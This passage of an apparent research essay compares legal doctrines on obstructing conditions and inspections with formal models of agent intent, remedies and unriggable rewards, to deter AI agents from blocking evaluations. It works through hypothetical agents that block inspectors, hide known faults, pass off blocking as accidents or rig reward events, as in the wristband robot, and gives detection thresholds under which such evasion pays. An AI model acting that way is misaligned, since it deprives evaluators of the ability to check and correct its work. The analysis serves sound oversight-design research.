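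Suppose the agent blocks the inspector and scores 9. If the inspection were not going to happen whatever the agent did, leaving the inspector alone would score 10, so the agent would no longer block. The agent therefore intended to affect the inspection. The requirement of a smallest set excludes by-products. In the paper's example, a man plants a bomb at a lunch table to kill the cousin who stands between him and an inheritance. He would have planted it even if it could not affect the other guest at the table, so he did not intend to kill her.

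A second step identifies the outcome the agent intended, which is the one that is best for the agent among those it thought possible. For example, a surgeon whose patient dies during a risky operation intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

Both definitions depend heavily on the choice of variable. Suppose that by giving up 1 point the agent can work more carefully and cut the chance of a fault from 40% to 10%. Careful work is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, compared with 6 for ordinary work. If the finding were just as likely to be favourable without the extra care, ordinary work would score 9, so the agent would stop taking that care. By this test the agent intends to affect the finding, so a ban on intentionally influencing findings would prohibit good work.

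The remedy is to protect the inspection instead of the finding. Careful work changes the finding by changing the fault, but it doesn't affect whether a working inspection takes place. Choosing what to protect partly serves the purpose that wrongfulness serves in court. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model. In one of their cases, a man diverts a runaway trolley so that it hits someone and stops before killing five others. He intended the death if the model uses a single variable for both the collision and the death, but only the collision if it uses separate variables.

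### Five acts

The table compares the legal and formal tests, with "inspection" as the protected variable. In each row, the agent can only perform the act or let the inspection go ahead as planned, and it chooses the act because it expects a higher score.

| Act | Legal tests | Control incentive on the inspection | Intent to affect the inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing better work | Not obstruction | No | No |
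| Asking for a delay | Not obstruction if the request is honest and the contract allows it | Only if the job could go out first | Only if the agent wants the job to go out first |
| Disputing the test's fairness | Usually not obstruction, even if the agent is mistaken | Yes, if the evaluator might call off the test | Yes, if that is why the agent objects |
| Withholding access | Obstruction if the agent had a duty to give access | Yes, if a fault is possible | Yes, unless the agent only wants to save effort |
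| Disabling the inspection | Obstruction | Yes | Yes |

Two agents may send the same message asking for a week's delay, one to repair a fault and the other so that the job can go out uninspected. A designer who knows what each agent expects to gain can use the formal tests to tell them apart. A court has to rely on the reasons the agents gave, and it may find nothing wrongful in either request if the evaluator freely agreed to the delay. If the protected variable were "an inspection on the agreed date", both requests would count as intentional interference.

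The sharpest disagreement is over whether argument counts as obstruction. Suppose an agent gets 10 points if a test is cancelled and 6 if it goes ahead. Objecting loses the agent 1 point and gives a 50% chance of cancellation, so it is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 7, while silence is worth 6. If the chance of cancellation were 50% either way, silence would be worth 8 and the agent would not object, so it objects with the intent of affecting whether the test goes ahead. The calculation is the same whether the test is fair or rigged, so the formal definition would count even a correct objection as an attempt at influence. Bensons, by contrast, was not liable even though its letter got the contract wrong.

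For agents that people may need to shut down, Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, avoid this problem by asking whether the human remains vigilant, rather than what the agent intends. A vigilant human requests shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse, given the information available. A true objection to a test can leave an evaluator at least as vigilant as before, while a misleading one may cause the evaluator to approve bad work. Carey and Everitt point out that a definition based on behaviour is easier to test because nobody has to look inside the agent or assume that it maximises a score. But it also permits some manipulation. For example, an agent could manipulate people into giving it more computing power while curing cancer, as long as the good outweighed the harm.

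The tests give the same result for disabling the inspection, unless someone else would have disabled it anyway. Suppose one agent cuts the power, and a second would have done so if the first had not. Under section 245, the first agent could try to show that the inspection would have failed regardless, and the second could have argued the same if it had acted instead. Under the definition of causation that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use, the first agent is still a cause. In their example, Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy waits to throw his if she does not. They hold fixed the fact that Billy did not throw, so the bottle would have survived without Suzy's rock, which makes her a cause. Evaluators who deal with several agents at once have good reason to prefer this definition.

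The tests also give different results for accidents. An agent that trips over the power cable did not intend to obstruct the inspection. But a party can breach a contract without being at fault, so if the agent had promised to keep the power on during the inspection, a court could find it in breach.

### Why omissions are difficult

An agent often withholds access by doing nothing. It does not unlock the door or send the records, just as Mackay did not dig a proper face.

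An agent fails to do countless things, so courts need a duty to identify the omissions that matter. The comments to section 245 say that good faith may require positive steps. In one illustration, a house sale depends on a bank approving the buyer's mortgage. A buyer who makes no reasonable effort to get the approval cannot use the bank's refusal to escape the sale. Bensons, however, could stay out of the permit application. How much help a party owes depends on the contract and on what a judge is willing to add to it, which an agent cannot always predict.

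The formal definition of intent has the same problem when it compares an act with alternatives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the modeller choose the alternatives and suggest that doing nothing is often a natural one. Doing nothing can't serve as the alternative when it is the conduct in question, because the test cannot compare an act with itself. The choice of alternative also changes the result. In one example, a person takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both effects if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay.

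If the designer lists every helpful act as an alternative, the definition covers too much. Suppose the inspector's gauge is broken and the agent could repair it for 1 point. Leaving it broken is worth 10 and repairing it 5, so the agent has a motive to leave it. Under the formal test, the agent intends to affect both the inspection and its own effort, even if nobody asked it to maintain the gauge.

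In other cases the definition covers too little. Suppose an agent that knows its job is sound scores 10 by keeping the door shut and 9 by opening it, because opening it takes 1 point of effort. If opening the door took no effort, both choices would score the same, so the agent intends only to save effort. It also has no control incentive, because the inspection would not change its score. But the evaluators still get no inspection, and from outside they cannot distinguish this agent from one hiding a fault.

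Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness is a separate measure that does not require intent. It starts with how much the agent's conduct raises the chance of a bad outcome compared with an alternative, and it is reduced if the alternative has a higher cost to the agent. For example, an agent that withholds access without knowing whether its job is sound might raise the chance that a faulty job goes out from 0 to 0.4. If giving access has a cost 1 point higher, and the modeller weights cost on a scale of 4, the degree of blameworthiness is 0.4 × (4 − 1)/4 = 0.3. The modeller may use the probabilities the agent should have assigned instead of those it did, so an agent cannot excuse itself by never checking its work. Doing better work scores 0 when compared with doing ordinary work, because it makes a faulty job less likely to go out.

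Someone must still decide which alternatives were open to the agent. The most practical approach is probably to write a short list of duties, such as opening the door at the agreed time, handing over specified records and reporting any known fault in the instruments. Complying with the list is then the alternative used in the formal tests, and failing to comply is the breach used in the legal ones. A longer list would cover more omissions but also lead to more false accusations against agents that had merely overlooked an item.

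## Choosing a remedy

Evaluators who have proved that an agent obstructed a test still have to decide how to respond. They can treat the test as failed, make the agent compensate for the harm it caused, take away what it gained, or allow more time for the test. Courts have used all four responses, and the choice can matter as much as the finding of obstruction. In an English dispute over three oil tankers, the buyers accepted that they had breached their contracts, but one remedy would have cost them almost $5 million and another would have cost them almost nothing.

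### The tanker deposits

In late April 2020, King Crude Carriers and other companies agreed to buy three second-hand tankers. Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *King Crude Carriers SA and Others v Ridgebury November LLC and Others* (2025) gives the prices as $17.4 million, $19.4 million and $12.6 million. Each contract required the buyer to pay a 10% deposit into an account held by a firm of solicitors, within three banking days after the firm confirmed that the account was open. The firm needed identification documents from both sides to open the account. The buyers never sent theirs, so the firm could not open the accounts and the three days for payment never began. The sellers ended the contracts and claimed the deposits, which totalled $4.94 million according to Gatehouse Chambers' *King Crude Carriers SA -v- Ridgebury November LLC [2024] EWCA Civ 719* (2024).

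The sellers claimed this money as a debt because damages would have brought them almost nothing. Slaughter and May's *The Contract Prevails* (2025) explains that a creditor suing for a debt only has to show that the sum is due, while a party suing for damages has to prove a loss. The courts decided the legal question on assumed facts, including that tanker prices had risen after the parties agreed on the sales. If the $17.4 million ship would have sold for $18 million by the time the contract ended, the seller was left with a ship worth more than the price it had agreed to accept. It had therefore lost nothing, and a court would award only nominal damages, a token sum. The deposit on the same ship, claimed as a debt, would be $1.74 million whatever the market did.

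A majority of the arbitrators found for the sellers, but the High Court reversed their decision in 2023. In 2024 the Court of Appeal unanimously found for the sellers, holding that a debtor generally cannot rely on the failure of a condition if the debtor's own breach caused the failure. The Supreme Court unanimously found for the buyers on 12 November 2025.

### Why the Supreme Court refused

The Supreme Court gave six reasons for keeping deemed fulfilment out of English law:

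1. The rule came from civil law, the family of legal systems descended from Roman law. Lord Watson had cited no English cases for it in Mackay v Dick.
2. Later English cases were inconsistent, and those that seemed to support the rule could have reached the same result by awarding damages.
3. The rule would upset the law on the sale of goods. In Colley v Overseas Exporters (1921), a buyer failed to name a suitable ship for the goods, so ownership never passed to it. Treating the condition as met would have made the buyer owe the full price for goods that the seller still owned. The judges found no principled way to confine the rule to other cases.
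4. The rule relies on a fiction, and fictions obscure a court's reasoning.
5. English courts decide what is due from the terms of the contract, including implied ones. This respects what the parties agreed and makes results more predictable.
6. Rejecting the rule causes no injustice, because the innocent party can claim damages.

The sellers also argued that the contracts, properly read, made the deposits due anyway. English courts sometimes presume that a contract does not let a party take advantage of its own wrong. According to 7KBW (2025), the chambers of one of the buyers' barristers, the Supreme Court limited this presumption to cases where a party uses its own breach to end a contract or claim a benefit under it. The buyers were only resisting a claim, which the court called "purely defensive". The judges also refused to add a term to the contracts. One proposed term would have made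 the buyers pay into accounts that did not exist, and another would have sent the money straight to the sellers, which the parties had not agreed to.

The court accepted that its decision could leave the party in breach better off. It said that contract law permits efficient breach and that the defendant "may therefore profit from its wrong". A breach is efficient if the party in breach still benefits after fully compensating the other side. CMS's *Contract is King* concludes that the breach seems to have been a risk worth taking for these buyers.

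The first two reasons matter little outside England. The fourth and fifth are mainly reasons to write the remedy into the rules. Both law firms advise parties who want a condition to stop applying after a breach to say so in the contract. The sixth reason matters more to someone designing a rule for agents, because it depends on the assumption that the victim's loss is a good measure of what the wrongdoer should pay.

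### The case for the Court of Appeal

The Court of Appeal reasoned that a seller asks for a deposit partly because the sum may exceed any damages it could prove, so limiting the seller to damages takes away what it bargained for. The buyers' lawyers said the sellers would get a windfall, but the court replied that it was holding the buyers to their bargain. Lord Justice Nugee found it straightforward that a buyer still owes the deposit if it fails to take the steps it promised to take to get the account opened.

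The Supreme Court's result can also favour a buyer that defaults early. The UK Supreme Court's summary of a later case describes The Griffon, a Court of Appeal decision on an earlier version of the same standard contract, which let sellers recover the full deposit after they ended the contract because the buyers had not paid it. A buyer that stops the account from opening owes only damages, while one that lets it open and then fails to pay owes the whole deposit under The Griffon. The buyers in the later case have challenged that decision. Rules for agents will have a similar gap if they score a failed inspection at 0 but penalise a missing one only for the harm its absence causes.

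Before the Supreme Court reversed the Court of Appeal's decision, *The place of deemed fulfilment of condition* (Chu, 2025) defended the result on different grounds. If a debt depends entirely on something the debtor may choose to do or not, the debtor has not really promised anything. Courts therefore read such conditions narrowly where that fits what the parties intended. In Dallman v King (1837), a landlord had to let a tenant deduct expenses from the rent if the landlord approved them. The court held that he could not withhold approval capriciously, and that the condition no longer applied if he did. On this reading, the condition does not cover a case in which the buyers unjustifiably refused to help open the accounts, so the court need not treat the accounts as opened.

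Chu also points out that the maxim against profiting from one's own wrong does not determine the remedy. A court could obey it by awarding the deposit or by taking away whatever the buyers had saved. Kennedy and Morton, in *The Death of Deemed Fulfilment*, had agreed with the Court of Appeal's decision but welcome the certainty the Supreme Court brought.

The Court of Appeal's argument about incentives is stronger than the Supreme Court's, but the Supreme Court argues more persuasively for leaving parties to write their own terms. People who design evaluations write their own terms, so they can include the Court of Appeal's result in them and avoid its legal difficulties.

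### Taking away the gain

In 1882 sixteen-year-old Elmer Palmer poisoned his grandfather Francis, whose will left Elmer most of a farm and other property. Francis had recently remarried and had shown some intention to change the will. According to the New York Courts' *Riggs v Palmer*, Elmer killed him to prevent the change and to get the property sooner. Two of Francis's daughters sued, and in 1889 New York's highest court decided that Elmer could take nothing. The statutes on wills made no exception for murderers, but Judge Earl relied on the maxim that nobody may profit from his own wrong.

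Earl said that the decision added nothing to Elmer's punishment, because it took away no property he already had. Judge Gray dissented and called it an additional penalty, which the court had no power to impose. He also cited older cases in which people had benefited from obstruction. In one, from Kentucky in 1820, a beneficiary snatched a will and kept it by force so that its maker could not destroy it, and the court let the will stand.

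Whether Elmer lost more than he gained depends on the baseline. Suppose there was a 40% chance that Francis would have cut him out of the will. Without the murder Elmer could have expected 60% of the inheritance, so the murder gained him the other 40%, and a court that took everything took more than he gained. The equivalent in the running case is scoring a blocked job at 0 instead of 6. Earl's baseline was what Elmer had before the murder, when he owned nothing and might never have inherited. Few people would want a court to pay a murderer his 60%, but that is a judgment about what he deserves, and Gray was right that taking the 60% goes beyond removing the gain.

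In *Attorney General v. Blake and Another* (2000), the House of Lords took away the profit from a breach of contract that had caused no financial loss. George Blake joined British intelligence in 1944 and signed a promise not to disclose official information. He secretly worked for the Soviet Union from 1951, escaped from a British prison in 1966 and fled to Moscow. He later published his memoirs, which broke the promise. The information was no longer secret when he wrote the book in 1989, so the government had no loss to be compensated for. The Lords voted four to one to award it a sum equal to what the publisher still owed Blake, about £90,000.

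Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading speech, considered this remedy exceptional. He suggested asking whether the victim had a legitimate interest in preventing the profitable activity, and thought that no member of the secret service should have a "financial incentive" to break the promise. He did not think a cynical and deliberate breach would be enough by itself. Lord Hobhouse dissented because he considered the award a punishment. He noted that the government could have asked a court to stop the book in 1989, and warned that such awards could badly disrupt ordinary commerce.

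An evaluator's interest is usually closer to the secret service's than to the tanker sellers'. The sellers wanted money, and a rising market made up for their lost sale, whereas the secret service needed its members to keep quiet, whether or not it could put a price on each disclosure. Evaluators inspect to find faults before they do harm, and a blocked inspection also hides the evidence evaluators would need to prove a loss.

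Courts have a milder version of this remedy. In Wrotham Park (1974), which Lord Nicholls discusses, a developer built houses it had no right to build, without lowering the value of the neighbouring estate. The judge awarded the estate 5% of the developer's expected profit as a reasonable price for permission. Such an award would work like a fee for skipping inspections if applied to an agent. In the running case, the agent's net gain from blocking is 3, so it will keep blocking and paying if the fee is below 3.

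### Extending the time

A building contract usually sets a completion date and a fixed sum that the builder owes for each week of delay, called liquidated damages. Construction law has its own prevention principle for cases where the owner holds up the work and then demands this money. According to Smith's *The "Prevention Principle" and Conditions Precedent*, the owner loses the right to the fixed sum and has to prove its actual loss, and the builder has to finish within a reasonable time instead of by the original date. The court does not treat the work as finished or have to decide when the builder would have finished without the interference.

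The prevention principle does not apply if the contract gives the builder extra time for delays that the owner causes. In *North Midland Building Ltd v Cyden Homes Ltd* (2017), the contract for a large house in Lincolnshire allowed such extensions but excluded any delay that coincided with one for which the builder was responsible. The owner assessed 163 days of delay over lighting and 26 over roofing, found that both coincided with the builder's own delays, and allowed only 9 days for bad weather. Late completion cost the builder £5,000 a week. The builder argued that the prevention principle overrode the clause, but Mr Justice Fraser, in the High Court, found that the clause was "crystal clear" and that the parties were free to agree to it. The Court of Appeal upheld his decision and, according to CMS's *Court of Appeal upholds concurrent delay exclusion and clarifies prevention principle*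 (2018), held that the principle works through implied terms, which the parties can exclude.

Evaluators can also lift a deadline and hold a job back until they have inspected it. Unlike changing the agent's score later, this spares them the loss from a faulty job.

Extending the deadline works only while a test is still possible and the agent gains nothing by waiting. A developer that may keep selling an AI system until it is evaluated would benefit from an open-ended extension. The rules should therefore suspend the benefit along with the deadline. They should also set a new date, because "a reasonable time" could lead to another dispute.

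### The remedies in the running case

An agent that has not checked its work expects 6 if it lets the inspector in and 9 if it blocks the inspection unnoticed. If the evaluators catch it blocking, it gets −1 when they treat the inspection as failed and 5 when they score the job at its expected result. A late inspection also gives it 5 on average, but the score then depends on the actual job, so the agent gets 9 if the job is sound and −1 if it is faulty.

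Compensation depends on the evaluators' loss, which is unrelated to the agent's gain. If the evaluators lose 20 points on a faulty job, their expected loss is 0.4 × 20 = 8, and an agent that has to compensate them ends with 9 − 8 = 1. If they lose only 2, the expected loss is 0.8 and the agent ends with 8.2. Blocking is then profitable even though the evaluators catch every blocker and recover every point they lose. It stops being profitable once the loss per faulty job reaches 7.5.

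A defender of efficient breach would accept this result. An agent that fully compensates the evaluators bears their losses as well as its own, so its score equals the combined total. When the evaluators lose 2 from a faulty job, blocking raises that total from 6 to 8.2, and the inspection was arguably not worth holding. But in that case the evaluators could cancel it themselves. Leaving the decision to the agent makes sense only if the evaluators can measure their losses accurately. If they estimate the loss from a faulty job at 2 when it is really 20, the agent compensates them by 0.8 for each blocked inspection, but they lose 8.

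### When some obstruction goes undetected

So far the evaluators have caught every blocker. Let *d* be the probability that they catch one, *g* the gross gain from obstruction and *c* its cost to the agent. If the evaluators only take back the gain, the agent always pays *c* and keeps *g* with probability 1 − *d*, so its average net gain is (1 − *d*)*g* − *c*. Obstruction stops paying when

*d* > 1 − *c*/*g*.

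With *g* at 4 and *c* at 1, the threshold is 75%, as worked out earlier. It depends heavily on how much blocking lowers the agent's score. If blocking lowered the score by only 0.2, the evaluators would have to catch more than 95% of blockers. A better lock that raised the loss to 2 would bring the threshold down to 50%.

Now add a penalty *F* on top of the gain. A blocker that is caught loses *g* + *F*, so its average net gain is *g* − *c* − *d*(*g* + *F*), and obstruction stops paying when

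*d* > (*g* − *c*)/(*g* + *F*).

Treating the inspection as failed adds a penalty of 6, so the threshold is 3/10, or 30%.

Recovering only part of the gain has the same effect as catching only some of the blockers. Blake's publisher had already paid him about £60,000, which the government could not practically recover. The award therefore reached only about three-fifths of the £150,000, even though his breach was in a book on public sale. Taking back three-fifths of the gain from every blocker in the running case would leave each with 9 − 2.4 = 6.6, so each would still do better by blocking.

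### Honest agents

An inspection can also fail by accident, for example because the inspector falls ill or a power cut wipes the results. If the evaluators wrongly blame the agent, what it loses depends on the remedy. The table assumes that the agent has not checked its work and that the evaluators charge their average loss as compensation.

| Remedy | Blocker's score if caught | Detection rate needed to deter | Honest agent's score if wrongly blamed |
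|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the inspection as failed | −1 | Above 30% | 0 |
| Compensation, if a faulty job costs 20 | 1 | Above 37.5% | 2 |
| Compensation, if a faulty job costs 2 | 8.2 | No rate is enough | 9.2 |
| Score the job at its expected result | 5 | Above 75% | 6 |
| Inspect late | 5 on average | Above 75% | 6 on average |

An honest agent could have expected 6 from the inspection. Scoring the job at its expected result, or inspecting it late, therefore takes nothing from the agent on average. Treating the inspection as failed takes 6, the same penalty *F* that made the rule effective at low detection rates.

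False accusations also weaken the deterrent, because an agent has less reason to behave well if it may be punished anyway. Let *a* be the probability that an honest agent loses its inspection by accident and gets the blame, and suppose that it otherwise expects 6 as before. Honesty is then worth 6 − *aF*, and obstruction stops paying when

*d* > (*g* − *c* + *aF*)/(*g* + *F*).

If *a* is 10%, the threshold for treating inspections as failed rises from 30% to 36%, and honest agents lose 0.6 points on average. A larger penalty lowers the threshold, but never below *a*. If evaluators punish honest agents as often as they catch blockers, no penalty will deter obstruction.

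The penalty needed also rises quickly as the rate of wrongly punishing honest agents approaches the rate of catching blockers. Evaluators who catch a quarter of blockers and never punish an honest agent need a penalty above 8. If they catch the same share but wrongly punish 10% of honest agents, they need a penalty above 13.3, and honest agents lose more than 1.3 points each on average.

The better a rule deters obstruction, the larger the share of missing inspections caused by accidents. Suppose that in 1,000 jobs agents block 20 inspections and accidents stop another 50. If evaluators treat every missing inspection as a failed one, they punish 50 honest agents along with the 20 blockers. If the rule then reduces the number of blockers to 5, about nine in ten of the agents it punishes are honest.

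One way to protect honest agents is to require proof of intent. South African law has kept deemed fulfilment, but Mondaq's *Fact or Fiction* quotes a formulation that applies it only if a party breaches its duty "with the intention of frustrating" the condition. This requirement would protect an agent whose inspection failed by accident, but evaluators would also catch fewer agents that block inspections on purpose. Suppose evaluators can show that an agent stopped the inspection in 40% of cases, but can prove intent in only 25%. Treating the inspection as failed would deter obstruction if evaluators could do so in 40% of cases, but not in 25%.

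English construction law can define prevention broadly because its remedy is mild. As the High Court noted in the Lincolnshire case, even an owner's legitimate acts can count as prevention if they delay the builder past the completion date. An owner who orders extra work has done nothing wrong, but it is still fair to give the builder more time.

Evaluators can combine the two approaches. They can hold a late inspection whenever one is missing, whoever was responsible, and treat an inspection as failed only if they can prove that the agent blocked it deliberately. For the late inspection, *d* is the chance that they notice one is missing, which should be far higher than the chance that they can prove who caused it. An honest agent has to wait, but its job gets the score it deserves. This does not help with a corrupted inspection or with a job that has already gone out.

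## Supplying the result of a test that never took place

If evaluators can no longer inspect the work but still want the score to depend on its quality, someone has to decide what an inspection would have found. Courts face the same problem when a party destroys evidence or silences a witness, and their response depends largely on why the evidence is missing.

### The jewel and the socket

A chimney sweeper's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was. The apprentice pretended to weigh it and took out the stones. The goldsmith offered the boy three halfpence, the boy refused and asked for the jewel back, and the apprentice returned the empty socket. The boy sued. According to the law report reproduced in Sterling Law's *Armory v Delamirie*, members of the trade told the court in 1722 what a jewel of the best quality would be worth if it fitted the socket. The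 Chief Justice told the jury to award that amount unless the goldsmith produced the jewel and showed it was worse.

The jury drew an adverse inference, which means it assumed that the missing evidence would have counted against the man who made it unavailable. Persey, in *Desert island judgments*, presents the case as one of the earliest examples. The socket limited the inference, because the jury could assume a stone of the best quality but not one too large to fit. The goldsmith could have defeated the inference by producing the jewel. If he still had the stones and they were poor, producing them would have saved him money, so his failure to do so was some evidence that they were good.

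### Records lost on purpose or by accident

Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers the loss of electronic records that a party should have kept for a lawsuit. e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)* gives the 2015 text and the drafting committee's notes. The rule applies if the party lost the records because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, and nobody can restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order only what is needed to cure the harm. The judge may presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only after finding that it intended to deprive the other side of them.

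The committee justified the limit by reasoning that someone who destroys a record to keep it out of court probably expects it to hurt him, while someone who loses a record through carelessness, even gross carelessness, may have lost something that would have helped him. Judicature's *Rule 37(e) The New Law of Electronic Spoliation* counts five federal appeals courts that had accepted negligence as enough, one of them in at least one case. The new rule does not change the law on physical evidence, so it would not apply to a missing jewel.

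The same reasoning applies to the running example. If an agent has not checked its work and lets the inspection lapse through carelessness, 6 is still the best estimate of what the inspection would have given. If the agent checked its work and then blocked the inspector, the estimate should be much lower.

### Silenced witnesses

A defendant in an American criminal trial normally has a right to confront the witnesses against him. Under the doctrine of forfeiture by wrongdoing, he can lose that right if he makes a witness unavailable, and the jury may then hear what the witness said earlier. In Giles v California (2008), a man who had shot and killed his former girlfriend claimed self-defence. Prosecutors used a statement she had made to the police a few weeks before the shooting, accusing him of attacking her and threatening to kill her. The Supreme Court held by six to three that he had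 forfeited his right only if he killed her in order to stop her from testifying. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought it was enough that his wrongdoing had made her unavailable.

A murderer usually knows that his victim will never testify, but he may have killed her for unrelated reasons. Similarly, an agent could ship a job early to please a customer, knowing that the inspector will arrive too late. If shipping early was wrongful, the agent would face forfeiture under Breyer's approach but not under the majority's.

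Forfeiture also differs from an adverse inference in that the jury gets a real statement and decides how much of it to believe, instead of assuming what the witness would have said. Whenever an agent blocks the full inspection, evaluators could similarly use weaker evidence that they would normally disregard, such as a quick automatic check.

### Why the average result can be the wrong substitute

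Scoring a blocked job at 6, the average result, leaves the agent with 5. Whether that deters it from blocking depends on what it knows about the job.

| What the agent knows | Score if it allows the inspection | Score if it blocks and gets the average | Score if it blocks and the evaluators infer a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the job's quality | 6 on average | 5 | −1 |
| The job is sound | 10 | 5 | −1 |
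| The job is faulty | 0 | 5 | −1 |

If every agent checks its work, the agents with sound jobs let the inspector in and the agents with faulty jobs block the inspection. In 1,000 jobs, about 400 would be blocked, all of them faulty. Evaluators who gave each blocked job the average score for all jobs would give it 6 points, but the average for blocked jobs is 0. Inferring a fault is therefore more accurate, and it also removes the gain from blocking.

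Scoring at the average even gives an agent a reason to check its work in secret. An agent that checks first and blocks the inspector only if it finds a fault can expect a score of 8 (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5), compared with 6 if it lets the inspector in.

Weaker evidence reduces this gain but may not remove it. Suppose the automatic check flags 80% of faulty jobs and 10% of sound ones. If the evaluators otherwise rely on the 40% fault rate, a flagged job has about a 16% chance of being sound and an unflagged job about 87%, so they would score them about 1.6 and 8.7 respectively. An agent that knows its job is faulty can then expect a score of about 3, or 2 after subtracting the effort of blocking, which is still more than 0.

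### The disclosure argument

Economists have a general version of this reasoning. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models a salesman who can report or conceal facts about his product but cannot misreport them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect that the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes the withheld information is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, reaches the same conclusion. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that sellers of better products want to make disclosures that sellers of worse ones could not truthfully copy.

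The argument still holds if agents are uncertain about their work. Suppose there are five equally common groups of agents, which correctly expect an inspection to give them scores of 10, 9, 6, 4 and 1. The overall average is 6. The evaluators start by giving a 6 to any job whose inspection is blocked, then lower that score to match the average for the jobs whose inspections agents actually block.

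| Score for a blocked job | What blocking is worth | Groups that block | What inspections of their jobs would have given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | Those expecting 4 and 1 | 2.5 on average |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | Those expecting 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | None | No blocked jobs |

Each cut persuades the best of the remaining blockers to accept inspection, which makes the remaining blocked jobs look worse.

The argument can fail if agents with sound jobs also have reasons to refuse inspection. An inspection might expose a trade secret, for instance. Suppose this would take 12 points from the agent in 60 of the 600 sound jobs in every 1,000. Those agents block, because an inspection would leave them with −2. If the agents with the 400 faulty jobs also block, about 13% of blocked jobs are sound, and the accurate score for a blocked job is 1.3. An agent with a faulty job would then get 0.3 from blocking and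 0 from an inspection, so it blocks.

The evaluators can stop this by committing to score every blocked job at 0. The agents with faulty jobs then let the inspector in, and only the 60 agents with sound jobs and secrets to protect still block. The rule deters obstruction, but the evaluators are then wrong whenever they infer a fault from a blocked inspection. They would do better to make inspections less harmful to these 60 agents, perhaps by using an inspector who has promised confidentiality.

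Accidents cause a similar problem if the evaluators cannot tell them from blocking. In the earlier example of 20 blocked inspections and 50 accidents, suppose all the blockers knew their jobs were faulty. About 20 of the 50 jobs that lost their inspections by accident are faulty too, so about 30 of the 70 uninspected jobs are sound and the accurate score is about 4.3. An agent with a faulty job can then get 3.3 by blocking the inspection and blaming an accident. Milgrom's argument excludes such cases by assuming that the buyer can detect withholding.

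### Events that the agent cannot rig

A designer who controls what the agent maximises has another option, which is to make the score depend on something that blocking cannot change. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call an event unriggable if nothing the agent does affects its probability. A policy, in their terms, is a rule that chooses the agent's actions, and a history is what the agent has observed and done so far. If *P*(*X* | *h*, π) is the probability of event *X* after history *h* under policy π, then *X* is unriggable if

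*P*(*X* | *h*, π) = *P*(*X* | *h*, π′)

for every history *h* and every pair of policies π and π′.

"The inspection finds a fault" is a riggable event, because blocking reduces its probability from 40% to 0. "The finished job has a fault" is unriggable once the work is over, assuming the agent can no longer alter the job. If the score depended on this second event, blocking would lose the agent 1 point and gain it nothing. But the designer should not make the event unriggable from the start of the work, because the agent would then have no reason to work carefully, as care could not affect its score.

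Armstrong and O'Rourke's main example is a robot at a concert where only adults may drink. Each attendee is equally likely to be an adult or a minor, and their appearance matches their age group two times out of three. At the door, the robot can give the attendee a wristband, refuse one, or check ID, which takes 1 point off its score. There is a 1% chance that a human then checks the attendee's ID, corrects any mistake, and deducts 1 point from the robot if there was one. Later the robot works at the bar, where it gains 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

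If the robot gives wristbands only to people who look adult, it can expect 1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300, or about 0.5 points per attendee. If it gives them to everyone, it can expect 0.99. So it gives minors wristbands in order to sell them drinks later. Like the supplier who bribes an engineer to approve software, the robot has caused the event it is rewarded for, and it has done so without preventing any test.

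### The policy counterfactual

The policy counterfactual replaces the riggable event with what would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. For the robot, Armstrong and O'Rourke choose the default of always checking ID. The new event *Y* is that the attendee would have a wristband under that policy. The robot works out its probability in two steps. It first estimates the starting situation *s* from its history, and then predicts what the default policy π₀ would have led to from there:

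*P*(*Y* | *h*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *h*) × *P*(*X* | *s*, π₀),

where the sum covers every possible starting situation.

Always checking ID would give wristbands to all adults and no minors, so *P*(*Y* | *h*) is the probability that the attendee is an adult. If that probability is *p*, serving a drink is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. Giving a minor a wristband does not change whether they are an adult, so the robot gains nothing by it and risks a fine. It now gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes to be adults. Following the default policy would have a poor expected score of −1, but the robot only has to consider what would happen if it did.

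In the running case, the default policy would be to let the inspector in. The formula then scores a blocked job at 10 times the probability that it is sound, given the agent's history. If the agent has found a fault, its history includes that discovery, so the blocked job scores 0 and the agent ends with −1. Outside evaluators do not have this history. If they use the general fault rate of 40%, they assign the average result again and the agent gets 5. Evaluators who draw an adverse inference are using the agent's conduct to try to work out what it knew.

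The formula must therefore use the agent's own probabilities. Let *q* be the probability of a fault as the agent sees it and *r* the probability that the formula uses. The agent expects 10(1 − *q*) from the inspection and 10(1 − *r*) − 1 from blocking, so it does better by blocking whenever *q* − *r* exceeds 0.1. For example, if the agent thinks a fault is 70% likely and the formula uses 40%, the agent expects 3 from the inspection and 5 from blocking. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true model of the world. If the agent's model is wrong, they want the designer to use it for the calculations anyway.

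A bad default policy can also restore the agent's gain from blocking inspections. Suppose the default is to do nothing, and the inspector cannot get in unless the agent unlocks the door. No inspection would ever find a fault under that policy, so evaluators who used it to fill in missing results would score every blocked job at 10, and the agent would again gain 9 by blocking. With the same default, Mackay could have argued that the digger would never have passed a trial at Carfin, because he would never have dug a proper face for it.

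### The causal counterfactual

Scoring a robot on what would have happened also gives people less control over what happens. If a human removed a drunk adult's wristband, a robot scored by the policy counterfactual would still have an incentive to serve that person, because they would have had a wristband under the default policy. With Armstrong and O'Rourke's causal counterfactual, the robot responds to the actual wristband but has no incentive to hand out extra ones.

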